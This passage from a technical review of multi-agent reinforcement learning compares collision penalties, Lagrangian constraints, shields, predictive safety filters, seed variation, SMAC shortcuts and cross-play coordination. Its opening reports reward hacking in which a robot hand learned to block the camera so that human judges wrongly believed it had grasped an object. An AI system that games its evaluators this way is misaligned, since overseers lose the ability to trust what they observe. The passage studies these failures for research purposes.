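None of these measurements closes the gap between the reward and the designer's intent, because they cover only outcomes that someone thought to measure. Foerster and his colleagues discovered the StarCraft escape by watching the agents, but watching can also fail. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers dealt with this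 by adding visual depth cues. Video from a single viewpoint could similarly hide a collision between robots in a team, so it is safer to compare the video with the simulator's record of positions and contacts.

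## Penalties, constraints and shields for safe and predictable behaviour

Monitoring detects a collision only after it happens. To prevent collisions, designers can penalise them in the reward, limit them with a separate constraint, block actions that lead to them, or correct each action just before a robot carries it out.

These methods can be compared using an example in which two robots in the landmark task have to pass through a narrow gap. The designers accept an average of at most 0.1 collisions per episode. If both robots drive straight through, the team earns a reward of 10 but collides in half of all episodes. If they take turns, it earns 8 and never collides.

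### Penalties

With a penalty of $w$ per collision, driving straight through is worth $10 - 0.5w$, so the team does better by taking turns only if $w$ is more than 4. With a penalty of 3, the team still drives straight through and has 0.5 collisions per episode, five times the limit. The reward doesn't include the limit, so the designers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error, and may have to do so again when the task changes. For example, if driving straight through later earns 11, a penalty of 5 is no longer enough.

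A very large penalty causes a different problem. With $w = 30$, driving straight through is worth −5 and staying still is worth 0, so robots that have not yet learned to take turns may stop moving and never discover that taking turns earns 8.

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2021) tested penalties in a simulated factory with up to eight agents. Each agent carries an item through a 5-by-5 grid of machines, has it processed four times and takes it to the exit. Most cells have room for only one agent. The specification requires the agents to finish quickly, use the right machines, stay on the marked paths, avoid each other and freeze during an emergency signal. An agent earns 1 for each processing task. It loses 0.1 per step, 0.1 for a path violation, 0.2 for operating a machine, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for ignoring the emergency signal.

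Most of the experiments by Ritz and colleagues test ordinary penalties, although they present these amounts as changes in a potential function. Their potential is a running count of finished tasks and violations, and it replaces the environment reward instead of adding to it. Its change at each step is therefore just that step's rewards and penalties.

Four agents trained with the path, machine and collision penalties broke the rules far less often than agents trained without them and finished just as quickly. Preventing collisions took a larger penalty than keeping agents on the paths. With eight agents, the penalties still reduced violations, but the agents took longer to finish. Ritz and colleagues then held back most of the penalties until later in training. Eight independent learners trained this way ended with almost as few violations as those penalised from the start and finished about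 as fast as agents without the extra penalties.

The collision results are encouraging, but this factory is an easy test because agents gain nothing by colliding. An agent "collides" when it tries to enter a full cell, and the simulator leaves it where it was. The robots at the gap, by contrast, gain time by colliding. In the factory, only the emergency signal creates a real conflict, because agents that ignore it finish sooner. When all penalties applied from the start, six agents obeyed the signal but failed to finish within the 50 steps allowed. Delaying the penalties allowed them to obey the signal and still finish in time.

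It is unclear why the agents learned, because Ritz and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 and the final potential to zero for this experiment. Every policy then earns the same total, since the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum, and there is no environment reward to distinguish the policies. Either the program differed from the description or the agents learned from errors in their value estimates.

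Ritz and colleagues also trained eight agents with VDN and QMIX, two centralised training methods that combine the agents' separate values into a team value. Under the full set of penalties, both produced more violations than independent learners. The likely cause is poorer credit assignment, because each independent learner received its own penalties, while agents trained with VDN and QMIX received only a team total.

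Collision penalties remain common. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one in a grid world and describes it as a soft safety constraint.

### Constraints that set their own penalty

A constrained method keeps collisions out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected number of collisions, the aim is to

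$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

with $d = 0.1$ for the robots at the gap. The Lagrangian approach turns this into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier, changes during training. The agents maximise $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

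where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the team exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. In an actor-critic method, a second critic estimates future collisions, and the actor learns from the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 1 and the robots always adopt whichever plan currently scores higher. At first they drive straight through, so each round adds $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ to $\lambda$. After about ten rounds $\lambda$ reaches 4, the weight the designers would otherwise have had to find by hand, and the robots start taking turns. Collisions stop, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round until driving straight through scores higher again.

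From then on, the robots drive straight through in about one round in five, which averages exactly 0.1 collisions per episode. But an engineer who saves the policy after one of those rounds deploys a team that collides in half of its episodes. Policies that change gradually can instead settle on a mixture, driving straight through 20% of the time for a return of 8.4. In both cases the constraint limits the average number of collisions but does not prevent any particular one.

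Many researchers also discount the cost, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) does for a single vehicle. With a cost discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A limit on discounted cost therefore permits more collisions than the same limit on a plain count.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) extended this approach to teams through two algorithms. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to MAPPO. MACPO updates the agents one after another, and each update accounts for the changes just made to the other agents' policies. It chooses the policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. MACPO calculates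 new multipliers at each update, so it does not rely on a multiplier rising gradually.

In simulated robot tasks, both algorithms were significantly safer than IPPO and MAPPO, with comparable rewards. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computation on most of the difficult tasks but does not guarantee that hard limits are met.

MACPO has the stronger theory, which promises that the team stays within the limit after every update. The promise rests on a bound for the cost of the new joint policy $\bar\pi$. For one agent's cost it has the form

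$$J_c(\bar\pi) \le J_c(\pi) + L_c + \nu \sum_h D_h, \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma_c \max|A_c|}{(1-\gamma_c)^2}.$$

$L_c$ is the predicted change in cost, $D_h$ is the largest KL divergence between agent $h$'s old and new policies in any state, $A_c$ is the agent's cost advantage and $\gamma_c$ is the cost discount factor. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and cost advantages of at most 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. To keep the last term below 0.1, the sum of all agents' divergences would have to stay below about 0.0000025 per update, which would make learning extremely slow. Practical versions instead limit the average divergence over sampled states. Zheng and colleagues point out that sampling errors and approximations prevent these versions from guaranteeing that every trajectory meets the constraint.

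Engineers discard both critics and the multiplier after training, as they do with any centralised critic. The deployed robots keep any cautious behaviour they learned, but nothing checks their actions before they take them. If the gap at the deployment site is narrower than in the simulator, the robots may exceed the limit of 0.1.

### SS-MARL and the case against penalties

Du, Gou and Cai (2025) claim in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* that reward shaping alone, by which they mean collision penalties, is ineffective at ensuring safety. Their method, SS-MARL, extends MACPO to several constraints per agent. It also uses a graph neural network to combine each robot's information about nearby robots and obstacles, giving more weight to the most relevant information.

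The tests used navigation tasks in which each robot had its own goal and there were as many obstacles as robots. The constrained methods had a limit of one collision per robot per 100-step episode. The others received a penalty equal to half the reward for reaching a goal. The table gives the average cost over 100 test episodes, apparently summed over the team, and the percentage of episodes in which every robot reached its goal. The results for SS-MARL and RMACPO, a version of MACPO with memory, are for the variants in which all robots share one policy network.

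| Method | Treatment of collisions | Network | Cost with 3, 6 and 9 robots | Success with 3, 6 and 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | Constraint | Graph | 2.06, 4.11, 7.00 | 100%, 93%, 3% |
| InforMARL | Penalty | Graph | 3.93, 11.65, 14.03 | 98%, 52%, 0% |
| RMACPO | Constraint | Recurrent | 7.72, 23.52, 38.20 | 87%, 0%, 0% |
| RMAPPO | Penalty | Recurrent | 10.42, 13.87, 38.06 | 96%, 6%, 0% |

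Among the methods with graph networks, the constrained one had about half as many collisions as the penalised one, or fewer, which supports the claim. Among the recurrent methods, the constraint helped only with three robots. It did much worse than the penalty with six and made no difference with nine. InforMARL, which combines a graph network with a penalty, had fewer collisions than RMACPO, which is recurrent and constrained, at every team size. The type of network therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between constraint and penalty.

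The constraint also did not ensure that trained teams met the limit. RMACPO's three robots averaged about 2.6 collisions each, and its nine robots about 4.2. SS-MARL stayed below one per robot when the robots shared a policy, but averaged 1.3 when each of three robots had its own. Du and colleagues are right that a penalty does not guarantee safety, and they report that raising the penalty further did not improve safety and stopped the reward from converging. Their results do not show that penalties are ineffective in general.

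SS-MARL scaled well. A policy trained with three robots succeeded in over 90% of episodes with 96 robots, with fewer than five collisions per robot in 200 steps. Du and colleagues also tried the policy on teams of three and six small wheeled vehicles, which completed their tasks without colliding. SS-MARL does not need its critics after training, but the robots must keep exchanging information with their neighbours.

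### Shields that block actions

A shield checks proposed actions against a safety rule and blocks those that could break it, regardless of the reward. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) explains how to build one for a team of agents.

The designers first write the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. To prevent collisions, the model might include only the robots' relative positions and how each joint action can change them. A program then treats safety as a game in which the environment chooses the next situation and the robots must respond with a safe joint action. It repeatedly removes joint actions that would let the environment eventually force a violation, until no such actions remain. The resulting shield can make a fast robot brake well before a wall, because it also blocks actions that make a later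 crash unavoidable.

A shield can give the agents a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let them choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second case, the training program usually penalises the agent for the unsafe action it proposed.

A centralised shield must receive every robot's intended action before any robot moves. At the gap, each robot can enter or wait, and only the combination in which both enter is unsafe. The shield allows the other three but has to communicate with both robots at every step. Without communication, each robot needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination drawn from the two lists has to be safe.

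Melcer and colleagues' algorithm starts from one safe joint action, such as both robots waiting, and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It can let robot 1 enter, because robot 2 can only wait. It then has to reject entry for robot 2, because both robots might enter together. This gives robot 1 right of way, but robot 2 has to wait even when robot 1 stays put and robot 2 could have entered safely. The algorithm also rejects actions that would leave a robot unable to work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

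In a grid world with two agents and 25 joint actions, the centralised shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions and the decentralised one 22.07. Melcer and colleagues tested both on four maps, with fixed and random starting positions and ten training runs per setting. There were no collisions with either shield, while the average without one ranged from 0 to 12.3 per 100 episodes.

Agents with the decentralised shield sometimes earned lower returns. With random starts on one map, their average return was 80.3, compared with 88.4 for the centralised shield and 89.1 with no shield, although results varied between runs. In another task, agents had momentum but could not observe their speed. From random starts, unshielded agents averaged 115.7 violations per 100 episodes and a return of 33.2. With decentralised shields, agents had no violations and a return of 80.5, because the shields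 could infer speed from successive positions.

These agents learned independently, without a centralised critic. The shield's guarantee holds with any critic at every step of training and deployment, as long as the shield stays in place and its model is accurate. An accurate model is hard to write, and Melcer and colleagues produced several versions with subtle but serious bugs before they had one. The size of a centralised shield also tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two agents, the version with momentum had 170,348 states before the program removed duplicate and unreachable states.

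Newer work tries to reduce these drawbacks. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart, so only nearby agents need a joint shield. It also describes a method by Brorholt and colleagues that puts agents in order and lets each one rely on guarantees from those before it.

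Some shields tolerate a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software for single agents that uses a model to calculate the risk of each action and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. Small risks can add up over an episode. If each of 25 steps carried an independent 1% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash would be 22%.

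### Learning a shield from collisions

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with the model and the written rule. The agents learn only from a signal that a violation has occurred. Each agent $i$ has a neural network that gives every action a safety score $F_i(s, a_i)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only actions that score above 0.5. The program combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action:

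$$F(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max\big(D(s, \mathbf{a}),\; \min_i F_i(s, a_i)\big).$$

Training moves $F$ towards 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. $D$ is an extra network that the agents do not use when they act.

If both robots at the gap gave entry a score of 1, the prediction for entering together would be 1, although the correct value is near 0. Training therefore has to lower at least one robot's score for entry. If it lowers robot 2's, the minimum is also low when robot 2 enters and robot 1 waits. That combination is safe, so $D$ adds the missing 1. The method also rescales each agent's scores so that its best action always scores 1, which ensures that every agent has at least one permitted action.

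Melcer and colleagues combined this shield with MAPPO and tested it in a grid world and two Overcooked kitchens, with ten runs in each. Unsafe actions fell to zero per episode as training converged. In the grid world, agents at first learned to collide immediately, because this ended the episode and avoided the small penalty for each further step. Once the shield learned to block these collisions, the agents found the goal sooner than agents trained without a shield.

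In Overcooked, unshielded agents kept colliding until late in training. Agents with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful and hardly moved, much like the robots at the gap with $w = 30$. Shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded ones.

A learned shield needs collisions to learn from, so it is unsuitable for training expensive robots from scratch. Once trained, it blocks unsafe actions only where its predictions are accurate, which is not guaranteed in unfamiliar situations. It works without the critic after deployment, but each agent needs to observe the full state. The method also assumes that a safe action always exists, which is false when a robot is already moving too fast to stop.

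### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter uses a motion model to predict a short way ahead and changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave each robot in a team its own filter. The robots had to keep a formation while moving its centre to a target. They trained with centralised critics and received a penalty when the filter changed their actions.

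At each step, the filter plans $T$ actions ahead by minimising

$$R_0\|a^{\text{policy}} - a_0\|^2 + R\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\|a_k\|^2 + D\sum_{k=0}^{T}\big(e^{-2d_{k,1}} + e^{-2d_{k,2}} + e^{-2d_{k,\text{obs}}}\big),$$

written here with single numbers for the weights $R_0$, $R$ and $D$. The first term keeps the robot close to the action its policy proposed, and the second discourages abrupt movements. The last grows as the predicted distances to two neighbours and the nearest obstacle shrink. The robot carries out only the first planned action, and the filter plans again at the next step.

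Dawood and colleagues compared their method with the filter on and with it removed after training, over 1,000 simulated trials per setting. They also trained MADDPG, which has centralised critics too, with and without the filter.

| Method | Collisions, open space | Timeouts, open space | Collisions, with obstacles | Timeouts, with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
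| Filter removed after training | 1.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| MADDPG | 57.7% | 32.8% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| MADDPG with filter | 0% | 89.6% | 0% | 92.4% |

MADDPG's centralised critics did not make it safe, and although the filter did, the robots then mostly got stuck. Dawood and colleagues' method kept much of its caution when they removed the filter. Each trial ended at the first collision, so the 2.5% collision rate is about 0.025 collisions per episode. That is well within a limit of 0.1, but would be too high for robots that must never collide.

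The filter recorded zero collisions in testing, but this does not prove that it will always prevent them. The formula balances distance against the other terms using weights that the researchers tuned by hand, and it sets no minimum distance. The filter is also conservative, which limits larger teams. The researchers trained the policy with three robots, which reached 99% of their goals in a further test. With eight robots, the figure fell to 70%, and the remaining trials ran out of time.

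Dawood and colleagues also tested the filter on real robots. Teams with the filter had no collisions in ten short trials from five starting arrangements, while a team without it collided in most of the arrangements. Even robots with random, untrained policies stayed safe with the filter, so engineers could in principle train on real hardware.

Another filter, *DeepSafeMPC* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2024), passes MAPPO's proposed actions to a central controller, which uses a learned model to predict how the whole system will move. At deployment, this model needs the full state and every agent's action, so the team loses decentralised execution even though it no longer needs the critic.

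*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* proves that local controllers can prevent collisions at all times. Each agent's constraints include a minimum distance from every other agent, so every pair stays apart if all agents respect their own constraints. The proof requires all agents to start within the limits and their motion to meet several assumptions.

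The table compares the methods by when the collision limit holds and what remains after deployment.

| Method | What designers supply | When the limit holds | After deployment without the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A weight | No guarantee | Learned habits remain, unchecked |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | A cost and a limit | On average, if training converges | Learned habits remain, unchecked |
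| MACPO | A cost and a limit | On average after each update, in theory | Learned habits remain, unchecked |
| Shield built from a model | A safety rule and a model | At every step, if the model is right | Unchanged while the shield stays on |
| Learned shield | A signal for each violation | At steps where its predictions are accurate | Works while the shield stays on |
| Dawood and colleagues' filter | A motion model and weights | At every step tested, without proof | Works while the filter stays on |

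### Rewarding predictable behaviour

A team can stay within its collision limit and still be hard to predict. *ELIGN* (2022) makes predictability to teammates part of the reward. Each agent learns from its own experience to model how situations usually develop. It then applies this model from the viewpoint of each nearby teammate and earns more reward when its behaviour matches what that teammate would expect.

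Suppose two robots can both observe a landmark, and robot 1 is closer to it. Robot 2 expects robot 1 to cover it. If the bonus leads robot 1 to do so, robot 2 can look for another landmark without the two exchanging messages. Surprising behaviour can also be informative. If robot 1 turns away from the landmark, robot 2 might infer that there is an opponent it cannot see.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues take another approach, reducing randomness directly by subtracting a multiple of the entropy rate from the return. Neither bonus is potential-based, so both can change which behaviour is best. For example, a robot that never moves is very easy to predict. If taking turns earns 8 but brings a penalty of 9 for unpredictable movement, the robots would do better by standing still.

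Removing randomness can also create deadlocks. Suppose the two robots at the gap share one policy and receive mirror-image observations. If each enters with probability one half, then at each step they have a 25% chance of colliding, a 50% chance that exactly one gets through and a 25% chance that both wait, so the chance that they collide before either gets through alone is one in three. If the shared policy is deterministic, they either collide at once or wait for ever. Right of way solves this without randomness because it treats the two robots differently.

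Robots that are predictable to their teammates are not necessarily predictable to human overseers; it depends on the conventions the team learns. ELIGN's bonus depends on a model trained on an agent's own observations over many episodes, and a person watching the team has neither the model nor those observations. If robots have learned that a short swerve to the left means "I will take the landmark on the right", a teammate's model can predict the next move accurately while a person expects the opposite. In the example with the nearest landmark, a person would probably share the robots' expectation.

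Overseers may also care most about rare events, such as what a robot does when someone steps into its path. If this happens once in 1,000 steps, a model that predicts it badly can still have a very low average error, and the bonus would barely change. A direct test would be to show people the first few seconds of an episode, ask them which landmark each robot will cover, and compare their answers with the predictions of a teammate's model. It should include rare situations as well as typical ones.

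Overseers can rely on a written safety rule without understanding the policies. Someone who knows the right-of-way rule can be sure that robot 2 will not enter the gap while the rule requires it to wait. But such rules usually leave most behaviour open. In Melcer and colleagues' grid world, the decentralised shield still allowed an average of 22 of the 25 joint actions, and knowing the rule would not help an observer guess which of these the agents would choose.

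## How reliable learned cooperation is

A team that does well in one test may do worse after retraining, at a new site, with an unfamiliar partner or without one of its robots. Researchers have tested all these kinds of change, but few of their experiments directly compare critics or shaping rewards.

### Variation between training runs

The same method can produce a good team in one training run and a poor one in the next, because each run's random seed sets the networks' starting values and the random actions agents try.

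An average over a few runs can hide this. Suppose 70% of a method's training runs produce a team that wins 99% of its battles, and the other 30% produce a team that wins 20%. The average win rate over many runs is 75%, although no team performs at that level. A researcher who trains three teams has a 34% chance of getting three good ones, and would report a win rate of 99% with no variation. If two researchers each trained three teams with this method, their averages would differ 65% of the time, by at least 26 points. They could easily conclude that one had a better method.

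*GRASP* (2026) reports that its new method won an average of 78.3% of battles on one difficult map in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points over three runs. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, these figures imply that two of the teams won nearly every battle and the third won about 37%. MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, averaged 61.9% on the same map with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. Centralised critics can make policy updates noisier, but the comparison cannot show whether the critic caused this variation because it did not include IPPO, which has no centralised critic. The paired tests by Lyu and colleagues, usually with 20 runs per method, are better evidence of the critic's effect.

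In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Reported win rates for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, varied widely between papers on one SMAC map, and differences in software version and training time explained only part of the variation.

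Researchers can also change a result by choosing which maps to report. In the original SMAC experiments, which trained each of four methods five times on 14 maps, QMIX did better than VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Many papers report results on about six maps. The four methods differ in several ways besides their use of shared information, so this reanalysis does not isolate the effect of a centralised critic either.

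Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, 32 test episodes at each evaluation and 95% confidence intervals. In the example above, ten runs would reduce the chance of seeing only good teams from 34% to 3%. To combine results from several maps, they recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier but leaves out the worst quarter of results, which matter most for safety. They also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceeded each score and so keep the failures visible.

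Even ten training runs are too few to find rare failures reliably. If one run in ten produces a dangerous team, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will produce none. A researcher would have to train 29 teams to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one.

The share of papers reporting their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in a follow-up audit of 29 papers from April to December 2022 (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023, *How much can change in a year?*). Published results for QMIX still varied widely on all but the easy maps. The number of runs still differs between papers in 2026, with some using ten per setting and others, such as *GRASP*, using three.

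Variation between training runs is less dangerous if engineers test every trained team and deploy only those that pass. The performance of the chosen team then matters more than the method's average. But this works only for failures that the tests can reveal, and tests often repeat the training conditions.

### Winning without looking

On many of the original SMAC maps, agents can win without observing the battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only the time step and their own identity number, although the algorithms still had access to the full state during training. Such an agent can only follow a schedule, such as moving left at step 3 and firing at step 10, whatever the enemy does.

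On several StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) maps, MAPPO agents that observed only the time step and their own ID won about as often as agents with normal observations. On a few others they won less often but still did well. There were only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX learned a good fixed sequence of actions. Fixed sequences can work because each SMAC map starts every battle with the same units in the same places, so a sequence that wins once will usually win again. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's learned values from the time step alone, and the error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode.

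A win rate near 100% on these maps is therefore weak evidence that a team can adapt. The agents may have learned a fixed routine. They would then be very predictable in the usual battle but could fail if an enemy started somewhere else.

SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions in every episode and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges. Agents that followed a schedule failed on every SMACv2 map. The test battles come from the same distribution as the training battles, so they measure whether a team can handle new combinations of familiar elements, but not how it would cope with unit types absent from training.

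When Ellis and colleagues trained standard algorithms on SMACv2, the teams won roughly half their battles against equal numbers of enemies and very few when outnumbered. MAPPO and IPPO differ mainly in that MAPPO has a centralised critic, and they performed almost identically, which suggests that the critic added little. Each result rests on only three training runs. The experiment did not test the effect of reward shaping, because every method trained on the same kind of shaped reward as in the original benchmark.

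In a harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to keep seeing it, and in the strictest setting its teammates cannot see that enemy at all. With six agents against five enemies, MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled in the strictest setting. Although the training program had the full state, the agents did not learn to work around what they could not see.

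Newer methods have raised scores on SMACv2, but not to the level reached on the original maps. The table gives final win rates, averaged over five training runs, from *MAGIC* (2026), which shares its name with the method it introduces.

| Map | Benchmark | Could a fixed schedule do well? | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | Original | Yes | 92.4% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| MMM2 | Original | Yes | 74.2% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
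| 5m_vs_6m | Original | No | 78.5% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Original | No | 58.6% | 71.2% | 85.2% |
| corridor | Original | No | 48.2% | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| Protoss, five against five | SMACv2 | No | 36.8% | 47.5% | 66.5% |

Of the 15 maps, all three methods did worst on the SMACv2 map, where the team is not outnumbered. On the original benchmark, *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports best scores of 89% to 100% on six maps, including 99.2% on corridor.

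The shaped reward makes these scores harder to interpret. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that return and win rate did not match on SMACv2, and argues that return is the better measure because the agents learn to maximise it. Return is a reasonable measure for comparing learning algorithms, but the benchmark's stated goal is to win battles, so a team that earns more reward without winning more often has not become more reliable at the task.

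### What other benchmarks require

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shortcuts in 37 tasks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, using ten runs per setting. Memory significantly improved the score in only 16 tasks, although in theory agents with a limited view should generally need it. In the other tasks, agents without memory did about as well by reacting to what they could see at that moment.

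The landmark task was one of the 16, and agents there also appeared to rely on what their partners had seen and done, which helps them avoid choosing the same landmark. This reliance on observations also makes agents more sensitive to noise. When Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of IPPO agents, their performance fell further on the landmark task than on a communication task in which the agents' actions depended less on what they observed.

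SMACv2's redesign may have made memorised schedules useless without making agents depend more on what their teammates know. In the audit, one agent's information helped to predict another's actions in two of three cases on SMACv2-style maps, the same share as on the original maps (six of nine). The audit counts a property as present if it appears with any combination of critic and memory, so these results do not show which critic makes a team more adaptable.

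### The two-lever game

A team can pass all these tests and still fail with a new partner. Suppose two agents each pull a left or a right lever without seeing the other's choice. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner pulls left | Partner pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pulls left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pulls right | 0 | 1 |

If the partner pulls left with probability $p$, pulling left is worth $p$ and pulling right is worth $1-p$. At the start of training $p$ is 0.5 and neither lever is better. As soon as chance makes one agent slightly more likely to pull left, left becomes the better choice for its partner, and as the partner pulls left more often, left becomes better for the first agent too. One training run ends with both agents always pulling left, and another ends with both always pulling right. Each team scores 1 when its own agents play together, but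 a pair with one agent from each team scores 0 every time.

Pulling left is a convention because it works only when the partner does the same, and pulling right would have worked just as well if both agents did it. Researchers detect such conventions with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Suppose eight runs produce four teams that pull left and four that pull right, and a pair scores 1 if both agents pull the same way and 0 otherwise. Each agent shares its convention with three of the seven other teams, so the average cross-play score is 3/7, or 0.43, compared with 1 when agents play with their own partners.

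Neither training aid removes the problem. A centralised critic learns that both matching pairs are worth 1, which gives the agents no reason to prefer either. Potential-based advice preserves both equilibria, but it can influence which one the agents reach. If learners choose actions by comparing values, a potential that favours the left lever may lead every run to end on the left. Agents from those runs would then work together, but they would fail with agents from another laboratory that favoured the right lever.

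### Other-Play and Hanabi

Other-Play is a training method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) to achieve zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practice. The designers identify which parts of a task are interchangeable, and the program then swaps those parts at random for one of the partners during training.

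Suppose the game has a third lever that gives a reward of 0.9 if both agents pull it. Ordinary training usually leads to one of the levers that give 1. Other-Play swaps left and right for one agent in half of all episodes, so agreeing on "left" produces a match only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Pulling the third lever together always earns 0.9, so every run learns to do that, and agents from any two runs score 0.9 together. This is 0.1 less than they could score with their own training partners. Without the third lever, Other-Play would not help, because every choice would earn 0.5 on average.

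Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes an arbitrary convention in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. A partner from another training run would take the hint as information about which cards are blue.

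Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with SAD, an existing Hanabi algorithm, coordinated well with their training partners but failed with agents from any other SAD team. Adding Other-Play significantly improved coordination between separately trained teams, and adding an auxiliary training task improved it further. The agents could still form some secret conventions, such as using any colour hint to request a particular move.

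Agents trained to cooperate can still do much worse with unfamiliar partners. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with their training partners and 17.36 when all three players came from different runs. In games that included bots trained to imitate people, the average was 12.18, about half the original score. The paper's own method trains its first agents to infer nothing from past actions beyond what those actions directly reveal, so they have no conventions that could differ between runs. Its agents lost far fewer points when playing with agents from other runs, and they did better than Other-Play agents with the imitation bots.

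### Overcooked and training for new partners

Overcooked has been the main test of cooperation with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared agents trained only with copies of themselves with agents trained with a model that imitated human players. The self-trained agents did very well together, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained to play with it. With real people, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what the person was doing.

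These experiments varied whom the agents trained with, so they do not show whether a different critic or shaping reward would have made the agents better partners.

Later work tries to give agents more varied practice. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that followed different conventions. In a test of four agents with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, only CoMeDi beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. This is weak evidence of better-than-human teamwork, because the p-value was 0.045 and four agents were tested. If all four had been only as good as the expert, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level could be as high as 20%.

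In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained agents only with themselves, varying the environment instead of the partner. The agents then cooperated successfully with unfamiliar agents and with people in environments they had not seen. A routine that depends on the position of one counter is of little use when the counter keeps moving, which may be why the agents learned more general ways to cooperate. The result challenges the common view that self-training cannot prepare agents for new partners.

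Cross-play usually pairs agents from the same program with different seeds, but in practice two engineering teams might write their programs independently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They made 22 versions of the program by changing details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each version eight times. Half of the versions played too poorly with their own partners to test further. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

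This result is encouraging, but the versions all came from one program written by one group. Independent engineers might also disagree about which parts of the game are interchangeable, which would change what Other-Play trains the agents to do. The agents were trained with IPPO, so the experiment provides no evidence about centralised critics.

Wolski and colleagues also show how a few poor runs can distort cross-play results. In one version, three of the eight runs produced weak agents. If every agent plays with every agent from another run, those three runs, 38% of the total, appear in 64% of the pairings. They therefore used each run in only one pairing per version when calculating their margins of error.

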